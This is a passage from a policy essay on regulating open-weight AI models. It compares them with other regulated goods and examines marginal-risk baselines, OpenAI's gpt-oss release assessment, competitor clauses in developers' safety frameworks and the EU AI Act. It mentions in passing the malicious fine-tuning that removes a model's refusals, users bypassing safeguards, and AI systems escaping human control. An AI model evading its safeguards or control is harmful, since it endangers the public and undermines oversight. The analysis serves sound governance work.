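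A developer can also give up control by publishing a model. If responsibility simply followed control, it would pass to someone else too, possibly a hobbyist abroad whom no court could reach. Buytaert avoids the worst of this problem by counting the release decision among the choices a developer controls, and he would let governments block a release in extreme cases. His principle therefore puts most of an open-weight developer's duties before publication, when the developer can still decide against release.

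Developers keep some control over a model after publishing it. Nobel and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot rebuild a model without its training data, so they may have to go back to the original developer to fix a deep flaw. By Buytaert's reasoning, the developer should keep some responsibility for flaws that nobody else can repair.

### Medicines and firearms

Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for software. He dropped the idea because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that approach. Before selling a medicine, a manufacturer must show a regulator good evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. The European Union excludes medicines from its general product safety rules because they already undergo this kind of assessment.

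The approach still suits AI products with one purpose. Researchers can test mammogram-reading software on scans from thousands of women and count the cancers it misses. No trial could cover everything people might ask a chatbot. Medicines law allows some open-ended use, since doctors in many countries can prescribe a drug for a condition the regulator never considered. But a trained, licensed person decides for each patient, and nobody makes such a decision when someone runs a private copy of a model.

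Gun laws focus more on the buyer. In the United States, licensed dealers must run background checks, people with felony convictions generally may not own guns, and machine guns face much stricter rules than hunting rifles. A 2005 federal law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, so the duties fall largely on dealers and buyers. A developer that hosts a model can vet its customers as a gun dealer does and, unlike the dealer, can quickly end their access. People who download weights from a public site usually aren't vetted.

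Gun regulators have also faced a similar problem. In 2013, the American group Defense Distributed posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department got the group to take them down within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online elsewhere. Gun control still had some use, because anyone using the files needed a printer and ammunition, and a government can restrict the sale of ammunition.

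Like the pistol file, dangerous advice about biology still leaves the attacker needing materials, which Zuckerberg expects to be easier to control than knowledge. Hacking offers fewer opportunities for such control because the attacker needs only computers, though the largest models require expensive ones.

### Explosive precursors and a threshold on potency

Some ordinary chemicals are also ingredients of homemade bombs. The EU's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors restricts several of them, but only above set concentrations. For example, people use hydrogen peroxide to bleach hair and disinfect surfaces, and anyone may buy a solution of up to 12% by weight. Between 12% and 35%, members of the public may have it only with a license, and each EU country decides whether to offer one. Above 35%, members of the public may not have it.

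Businesses that need the stronger solutions can still buy them, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, such as when a customer wants an unusual quantity, insists on paying cash and cannot explain what it is for. The law therefore requires some sellers to consider what a criminal might do with their goods, but it gives them specific tasks and does not make them liable for every bomb made with those goods.

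Concentration is an excellent basis for sorting peroxide into risk tiers because it bears directly on the danger and laboratories can measure it cheaply and consistently. The threshold also inconveniences few people, since households have little use for strong peroxide. Sorting AI models by training compute is more like sorting peroxide by how much electricity the factory used. A closer equivalent to a concentration limit would be a threshold on measured ability, such as completing 20 steps of a simulated break-in.

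That threshold would be much harder to apply. Kimi K3, for example, averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones but completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. It would exceed a 20-step threshold on its best attempt but not on its average. The average would probably understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying, but a rule based on the best attempt would depend on how many attempts the tester made.

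A model can also become more capable after release, as people fine-tune it and build better tools around it. A bottle of 10% peroxide does not get stronger on the shelf. A buyer who knows some chemistry could concentrate it, but would have to repeat the work for every bottle, whereas one person can improve a model and share the result with everyone.

Legitimate demand is also broader for models that can hack than for peroxide. Almost every organization with a network has a reason to want a model that finds its security holes, including many small ones that would struggle with a licensing process. A threshold on hacking ability would therefore burden far more people than the limit on peroxide does, including some potential victims of hacking.

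### Listed pathogens

Governments often regulate the most dangerous pathogens by listing them. The Federal Select Agent Program in the United States covers roughly 60 pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and it must report any theft, loss or accidental release. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratory. Because the list identifies pathogens and toxins by name, with exemptions for some weakened strains, inspectors do not have to measure how dangerous each sample is.

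A list of dangerous AI models would be just as easy to read but would soon be out of date. Developers release new models every few weeks, and anyone can fine-tune a listed model and post it under another name. A regulator would need a way to decide whether the modified model still counted as the listed one, and a small change in the weights can greatly affect whether a model refuses harmful requests.

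Pathogens, like model weights but unlike the other goods, multiply at no cost to anybody. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, even if the laboratory destroys its own samples, so the law concentrates on possession, before anything escapes. Controlling a model before it is published is also sensible if the evidence shows that the model would give many people the means to kill thousands.

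Comparing open-weight models to pathogens overstates the danger of most models. An escaped pathogen infects people without anyone's help, while a downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it. Only a few hundred American laboratories hold listed pathogens, and ordinary households have no use for them. Popular open-weight models have millions of downloads, presumably mostly for harmless work.

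Pathogen law also treats information more leniently than samples. Scientists published the full genome of the 1918 flu virus in 2005, and anyone can read it, but a laboratory must register to hold the reconstructed virus. Turning a genome into a virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas a computer can run model weights as they are. This difference weakens the argument, which a defender of open weights might make, that weights are information and deserve the same freedom.

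### What free copying changes

The table covers American law for firearms and pathogens and EU law for precursors. The other rows describe the usual arrangement in both places.

| Good | Sorting variable | Point of control | Who bears the duty | Is recall possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Risk in foreseeable use | Design and sale | Manufacturer, importer and seller | Yes, but owners may ignore it |
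| Cars | Vehicle type and driver's competence | Design standards and driving licenses | Manufacturer and driver | Yes, through registered owners |
| Medicines | Benefit and risk for a stated use | Approval and prescription | Manufacturer and doctor | Yes, for doses not yet taken |
| Firearms | Type of weapon and buyer's record | Sale | Dealer and buyer | Partly, since police can seize a gun if they find it |
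| Explosive precursors | Concentration | Sale | Seller and buyer | Yes, for unused bottles |
| Listed pathogens | Name on a list | Possession | Laboratory and its staff | Only before they escape |

Controls on sale carry over well to hosted models. When Anthropic limited Mythos to chosen organizations, it did roughly what a chemical supplier does when it sells strong peroxide only to businesses. Unlike the supplier, Anthropic also kept the product, because it did not release the weights, so a customer who broke the rules would have had no copy of the model.

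The result would be quite different if a developer gave vetted customers the weights themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 organizations each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing what they hold in a given year. If they hold bottles of peroxide, the expected loss is one bottle a year, which limits the harm. If they hold copies of the same weights, the chance that at least one copy gets out is about 63%, and one copy is enough to supply the world. With 100 organizations, the chance falls to about 10%. A licensing scheme that works for chemicals could therefore fail for weights unless the number of holders stayed very small.

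Consumer product law and Buytaert's layers work best for the products that companies build from models. A business that sells a tutoring app can be identified, has customers, and can usually update the app, even if the app runs on weights the business downloaded for free. Neither approach does much about a criminal who uses the same weights directly, because there is no business between the criminal and the weights.

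Free copying also changes how much risk a second dangerous product adds. Each extra faulty kettle can start another fire, so product law has good reason to judge it on its own, even if shops already sell kettles with the same fault. But anyone can already copy the first open-weight model, so a second that can do no more may have a marginal risk near zero, unless it is cheaper to run, easier to use or harder to detect.

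## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A developer about to publish a capable open-weight model can argue that the release will change little because people can already download a model almost as good. Checking that claim requires estimating the marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk under one of several possible baselines. If the baseline risk is already very high, a release can have a tiny marginal risk even though the absolute risk is very high.

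### The model and its publication

People who argue about marginal risk often conflate how much risk a new model adds with how much publishing its weights adds, compared with offering the same model as a hosted service. The table shows hypothetical figures for expected yearly losses from one kind of cyberattack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
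| The developer only hosts the model | $105 million | $135 million |
| The developer publishes the weights | $140 million | $140 million |
| What the model adds once published | $40 million | $40 million |
| What publication adds to hosting | $35 million | $5 million |

Model A's developer monitors its service well, so nearly all the added risk comes from publishing the weights. Model B's developer monitors its service badly, so attackers get most of what they want from it. A rule against publishing weights would prevent most of the harm from Model A but very little from Model B, whose developer needs better safeguards on its service.

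The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* addresses the second question for models capable enough to help cause pandemics. It estimates that open weights would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1%, compared with offering the same model only as a service, to justify the expected deaths. It says the benefits are probably smaller than that, though open weights do help safety research outside the AI companies. The estimate assumes that a developer that keeps its weights private can prevent most of the harm, which would be true of Model A but not Model B.

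### Six steps for one kind of misuse

Much of the current debate uses a method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed for assessing one kind of misuse at a time. The 25 authors included people from Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open-weight models, as well as many academics. One of their worked examples is an attacker who uses software to search other people's programs for security flaws:

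1. **Identify the threat.** The attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state, each with different resources.
2. **Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.** Attackers already had fuzzers, which bombard a program with odd inputs to see what breaks it, and free kits for testing break-ins.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Companies use the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their defenses so that one flaw does not expose everything.
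4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024, the authors knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open-weight models to automate this search. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell a criminal's search from a security team's.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.** Language models could improve fuzzers and explain what a piece of malware does.
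6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and do not lose much ground to attackers as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable for the models of the time, and the method requires a new analysis as models improve. A new analysis would have to rewrite step four, since security firms have used open-weight models to find the same kinds of flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found. The last assumption in step six also looks much less safe after Black October.

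The same steps gave a different result for fake intimate images, so a method that starts from existing harms does not always favor release. Photoshop had existed for decades, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But open-weight image models let people without editing skills make pictures of a specific person, sometimes on a laptop or phone, and users could easily get around the developers' guardrails. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and plausible defenses hard to find.

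They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. Four of the seven, including the one on biology, offered no evidence about marginal risk. None of the six incomplete studies could show on its own that open-weight models had increased the danger, though, as the authors say, that does not make them wrong.

A lack of evidence offers little reassurance, though, especially about future models. Kapoor and colleagues add that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits against the risk and cannot cover unforeseen threats.

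### The American government's 2024 report

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, took up marginal risk in July 2024, after President Biden's executive order on AI called for a study of open weights and 332 people and organizations sent comments. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

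- it is greater when the weights are public than when they are not;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller models;
- it comes from future models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

Under the first condition, only $5 million of Model B's $40 million would count. NTIA chose this approach so that open-weight models would not face stricter rules than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. The two positions are consistent if regulators use marginal risk only to decide whether open weights need special rules, and use another test to decide whether a model is safe enough to offer at all.

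NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government gather evidence, measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in capability, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It recognized that this plan had a serious weakness, because the evidence for a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the British and American testing institutes now measure the lag much as NTIA recommended.

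### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025 is an unusually well-documented example of a developer using this reasoning. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology or cyber, which is a fixed limit, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, which is a question of marginal risk. It answered no to both.

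Because a developer can do little to prevent harm after publishing a model, Wallace and colleagues emphasized "differential harm" more than previous OpenAI releases had. The term means the change in harmful capabilities compared with existing technology. They compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with OpenAI's own closed model, o3. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch.

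OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but did not do this to the Chinese models, so it probably overstated what gpt-oss would add to them. For biology, it also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. This second comparison may have understated the added risk, because real users of o3 faced refusals and could lose their accounts. Since nobody would monitor how an attacker used gpt-oss, the attacker might gain from it even if it was no more capable than o3.

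The marginal risk was small but not zero. In tests by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. On OpenAI's new test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss beat all three Chinese models by a statistically significant margin.

Outsiders had some influence on the testing but not on the decision to release the weights. The independent evaluator METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning method but did not assess the merits of release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI relied on "a moving target" and its own internal framework. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without publishing comparable evaluations.

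This criticism applies more to the second question than to the first. A rival's release makes it easier to say that gpt-oss adds little, but it does not make gpt-oss any less capable. But OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices, and measuring that requires deciding what the novices could otherwise have used. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any one of them being a clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk too.

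### One model under several baselines

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends limiting how much AI may increase existing dangers, such as cyberattacks. It recommends stating the increase as an amount of harm instead of a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Risks that only AI can create may have no baseline against which to measure an increase. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which estimates baselines from past incidents, notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline of this kind.

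Suppose a developer will publish a model only if it raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous project by less than 2 percentage points. With the new model, the chance is 5%. The figures are invented.

| Baseline | Novice's chance of success | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4 points | Fail |
| Technology available in 2023 | 1.5% | 3.5 points | Fail |
| The developer's previous model | 2.5% | 2.5 points | Fail |
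| The best closed model, with working safeguards | 2% | 3 points | Fail |
| The best closed model, if users can bypass its safeguards | 7% | None | Pass |
| The best open-weight model available | 4% | 1 point | Pass |

The same model passes or fails depending on the baseline. A developer that wanted to publish it could choose a baseline from either of the last two rows without falsifying anything.

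A comparison with no AI shows how far AI as a whole has changed the danger, which helps in deciding how much to spend on defenses. Researchers can approximate this baseline by giving a control group only the internet, but they need to block the AI answers that search engines now display. The technology available in a fixed year is a steadier baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic at the time used a 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before considering safeguards. The Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

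The developer's previous model is a convenient baseline because the developer has full access to it and a record of how people used it. But comparing a new model with it measures the developer's progress and gives little information about what an attacker could get elsewhere. A closed model from another company is a sensible baseline only to the extent that its safeguards fail to stop attackers from using its dangerous abilities.

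The best available open-weight model is usually the right baseline for predicting the effect of withholding a new model, since many attackers would use it instead. It is also the baseline that rises with every better open-weight release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with others on the market can be valuable, but it describes letting open-weight developers justify each release by comparison with their last as a "slippery slope".

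Developers have not agreed on which of these baselines to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed their safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify whether the baseline included existing AI models. If a developer reports "no significant uplift" without naming the baseline, a reader cannot tell which row of the table the result belongs in.

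### When the baseline is a competitor

Some companies have written the comparison with other developers into their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined thirteen organizations' frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

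The clauses differed. OpenAI could relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It would also have to judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic could do something similar, but promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind could adjust its security if comparable public models had weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon mentioned only the help a model gives beyond existing tools.

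Meta put a model in its "critical" tier only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test would exclude the second of two identical models, however dangerous both were. It could exclude both if their developers released them on the same day and each cited the other's model.

These frameworks change often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether a company applies such a clause properly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked Google DeepMind down for using competitors' risks to justify its own decisions. It also scored every company below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders can verify.

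Williams and colleagues break the reasoning behind such a clause into three steps. The company has to establish:

1. that the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold;
2. that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards;
3. that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

The first step is hard even for a company's own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The second step is hard because companies keep some safeguards secret, and testers who look only at a model's answers can miss them. A company under commercial pressure may also be too quick to believe that its competitor is careless.

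Open-weight competitors make these first two steps much easier. Anyone can download the model and measure what it can do, and the company can assume that determined attackers will remove the refusals. An open-weight release may therefore give closed developers the clearest excuse to relax their own safeguards. If they do, some of the resulting harm will come from people who never downloaded the open-weight model. A marginal risk assessment that covers only harm by people who download the model will miss this.

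For the third step, Williams and colleagues list conditions under which the total risk of deliberate misuse would stay constant. Attackers would have to know about the competitor's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra advantage from using both models together. The first two conditions are questionable, since an attacker may know only the famous model or lack the hardware to run an open-weight one. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold because two models may have complementary strengths, such as planning an attack and writing the code for it.

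Accidents add up even when all these conditions hold. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 1 in 100,000 users (an invented rate), a service with 10 million users harms 100 people. If a second company with 10 million different users weakens its safeguards to the same level, another 100 people are harmed, no fewer than if the first company's safeguards were strong. A developer can reasonably claim that its model adds little risk relative to competitors when the concern is attackers who can switch models, but the claim makes little sense for patients, because they don't seek out the most dangerous chatbot.

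### Small increases and a rising baseline

A rule that looks strict for each release can permit a large increase in risk over time. If each new model may raise the current level of risk by up to 10%, and the next developer takes the new level as its baseline, the risk can reach 1.1ⁿ times the original level after n releases. That is 1.46 times after four releases, about 3.1 times after twelve and almost ten times after 24.

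A developer that tried to triple the risk in one step would fail the test by a wide margin, but if twelve developers each raise it by 10% in turn, they all pass and the risk slightly more than triples. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It adds that an irresponsible developer can also raise the baseline for everyone at once by releasing a risky model.

Keeping the 10% allowance but always measuring it against the original level would be much stricter. If the first release used up the whole allowance, the second could add no further risk.

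Risk triples in this calculation because that is the most the rule would allow, but actual risk may rise more slowly. Models that give attackers nothing new add nothing to the total, however many appear. Defenders can also reduce risk between releases by fixing software or screening DNA orders.

European transport regulators use a version of marginal reasoning without this flaw. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new transport system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If no increase is permitted, the risk does not grow with the number of releases.

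This is hard to apply to AI because small increases in risk are hard to measure. The largest laboratory trial of novices was far too small to detect a 10% increase. Even a regulator who forbade any increase would therefore miss many small ones, and the level of risk would still rise over time unless the tests became far more precise or the regulator required a margin of safety.

### Krueger's objections

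David Krueger, the machine learning professor who told Canadian legislators that current tests cannot show a model to be safe, rejects marginal risk as a basis for these decisions. He compares an AI company to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make its own conduct acceptable.

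The example is persuasive, but it does not show a fault in marginal risk, because the second laboratory's marginal risk is large. If the two laboratories fail independently, the second nearly doubles the chance of at least one pandemic starting in a given month, from 1% to 1.99%. Regulators who calculated marginal risk honestly would reject it. A second AI system that might escape human control adds risk in the same way. A second open-weight model adds less risk if it is only as capable as one that a criminal can already download, since he could commit the same crime with either.

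Krueger also objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives. Some courts agree in comparable cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each company can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some places would hold all five liable. Otherwise, he could recover no damages because so many companies had harmed him.

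His third objection, that this reasoning discourages cooperation, is the hardest to answer on the companies' behalf. Suppose three developers are each about to publish a similar model, and the first to appear will add $30 million a year in expected harm. Each developer can predict that the other two will publish, so each calculates a marginal risk of about zero. If all three held back, that harm would be avoided. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly warns that if companies count competitors' expected releases in the baseline, each may act recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

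A government can use a different baseline from a company's. If all three developers are within its jurisdiction, it can restrict all of them, so it should compare the world in which they all publish with the world in which none does. If one company argues that a competitor will release a similar model next month, that is a good reason to regulate the competitor too. The government should include foreign developers' models in the baseline only if those developers would publish anyway.

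Krueger also raised more practical objections. A developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps while keeping the same overall pace. Small increases also add up across companies, so ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month. He also argued that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk would be about a third to a tenth of the total. Even a tenth is far too much if the total is a serious chance of human extinction.

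A reader replied that the last calculation is wrong when the danger is very high. In the reader's deliberately grim example, three companies each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first to build one will have failed to make it safe. The overall chance of disaster is 89.3%. With two companies it would be 86.4%, so the third company adds about 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted the correction and added that companies using similar technology may also succeed or fail together, which makes one developer's share harder to calculate.

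The correction strengthens his wider criticism in one respect. When several companies could each cause the same disaster, each company's marginal risk can be small even though the disaster is close to certain, so anyone who considered only marginal risk would see no reason for any of them to stop.

Another reader objected that people at AI companies believe they are improving the chances of a good future, so they don't justify their work by its small marginal risk. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk in institutions' rules, whatever individual employees believe. That answer is fair, since at least six companies had language about marginal risk in their frameworks.

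### What withholding a model can prevent

The best argument for marginal reasoning is that withholding something freely available prevents little. In the example of the novice, the best open-weight model already gives a 4% chance of success. Blocking the new model would keep that chance from rising to 5%, but could not return it to the 1% of a world without AI, because nobody can recall the older model. If the new model were no more help to the novice than the old one, blocking it would protect almost nobody, and hospitals and researchers who wanted it for other reasons, such as lower running costs, would lose it.

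A regulator who finds 4% intolerable needs measures that work whichever of the two models the novice uses, such as making dangerous materials harder to buy. Marginal risk is therefore a good measure of what blocking a particular release would achieve, but a poor guide to how worried to be.

Marginal risk can also be easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. But evaluators can give two models the same simulated break-in and see which gets further, even if they can't predict how many attacks will happen next year.

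### Remedies for the drift

A fixed baseline that excludes modern AI would stop the reference level from rising. The new model in the table would count as an increase of 4 points, twice the limit, regardless of what others had released. But the rule would keep blocking models at that level even after an equally capable open-weight model was available, when blocking them would prevent almost no harm. The Frontier Model Forum complains that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum represents companies that would bear this burden, but the problem is real, particularly for a national law that cannot reach foreign developers. A fixed baseline also leaves out changes unrelated to AI, such as a war that creates more attackers.

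Other dangerous industries cap absolute risk, so a company cannot meet the standard by showing that its competitors are just as dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

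Applying the cap to AI would require a credible estimate of the total risk, but engineers lack the long records of component failures available in aviation and nuclear power. The cap would also have to be divided among developers. An aircraft's risk comes mostly from that aircraft, whereas the risk of an AI-assisted attack depends on every model the attacker can get. If the first few developers use up the allowed risk, a later one may have to withhold a safer model. If the total already exceeds the cap, blocking new releases will not reduce it.

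A limit on the cumulative increase avoids some of this, because it requires comparing risk with its level on a starting date instead of estimating the total. Suppose a law allows each release to add 10% to the current level of risk, but caps the total increase at 50% above the level at the start of 2026. Four releases would bring risk to 1.46 times the starting level. A fifth would bring it to 1.61 times, so that release would fail unless it came with defenses that lowered the risk elsewhere.

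An independent body would have to keep the running total of added risk, since no company can be trusted to record how much of a shared allowance it has used. The testing institutes could begin with capability, which they already measure by counting the steps a model completes in a simulated cyberattack. If evaluators also compared each new model with the same model from a fixed date, they could report both what the latest release added and the total increase since that date.

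Neither figure would measure risk, because a model that completes twice as many steps does not necessarily cause twice as much harm. The total would also be harder to enforce than to record, because a foreign developer could use up the entire allowance with one release. The government would then have to choose between blocking later domestic models that added almost nothing and raising the limit, which would let the baseline drift again.

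## The European Union's tiers for AI uses and models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sorts AI into tiers in two separate ways, neither of which tracks the risk that successive releases add. One set of tiers covers AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and depends on how they are used. The other covers general-purpose models and depends on their capabilities, with training compute as the first indicator. An open-weight model can come under both, because its developer has duties for the model and each company that builds a product with it has duties for the product.

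### Tiers for uses

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, most emotion recognition at work | Nobody may supply or use the system |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan, safety parts of medical devices | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, let people oversee the system |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, mark generated content |
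| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none |

This is close to what Ng proposed to the US Senate, since the duties depend on the application instead of the model behind it.

Model weights become an AI system only when someone adds an interface or other software, so the use tiers mostly don't apply to a developer that only publishes weights. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants has the same duties whether it downloaded the model or pays for access to a closed one. The Act exempts systems released under open-source licenses, except those in the top three tiers, so the exemption removes very few duties.

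The developer of the weights may still have to help, because the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer whose model has been downloaded a million times can hardly sign a contract with everyone who uses it to build a hiring tool, and may not know that they exist.

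The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. According to its preamble, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected.

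The same regulation added two bans that depend partly on what a system can do. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may supply a system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The bans also cover a system whose capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the supplier has taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

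An image generator with no safeguards that produces these pictures as soon as someone downloads it would therefore be illegal. The rule is less clear about one that refuses until somebody fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning changes the model, which sounds like a significant modification, but it may take only minutes. After misuse comes to light, the supplier must also take reasonable corrective measures. The preamble takes into account how the supplier released the system, for example as open source.

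### Tiers for models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP of compute and can produce text, speech, images or video. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

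The upper tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. The Commission can also place a model in this tier on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results, and number of business and individual users.

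| Duty | Ordinary license | Qualifying open-source license | Systemic risk, any license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
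| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Which licenses qualify

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. It may require people to credit the original developer and to share modified versions on the same terms.

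Many popular licenses fail this test. A restriction to research or non-commercial use disqualifies a model, and so does a requirement that very large companies get separate permission. Meta's license for Llama 3.2 would fail because of the separate-permission requirement. A license may forbid particular uses only if they pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights and the restriction is proportionate. Developers may also verify who is downloading the model, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country.

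A company can sell related services and keep the exemption. If Moonshot charges for access to its own hosted copy of a model that anyone can download and use for free, the guidelines would probably not count this as charging for the model. The EU's liability directive may well treat the same business as commercial, so a developer could qualify as open-source under one law but not the other.

The exemption rests on the idea that a company needs less documentation from the developer if it can inspect the weights and read how to use them. The weights do not show what the model was trained on, so developers must still meet the two duties about copyright and training content. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code on copyright must also warn users in the documentation not to infringe copyright, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

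This reasoning explains why the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test whether it could help someone attack a power grid, but it does not require anyone to run that test, and by the time someone does, an attacker could already have the model.

### Duties at systemic risk and the Code of Practice

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so the notice can be due before training starts. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot leave the tier by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of meeting the duties.

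The Act requires developers in this tier to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls it relatively vague about how they should do so. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

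Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, a developer does the following:

1. It writes a safety framework with risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached.
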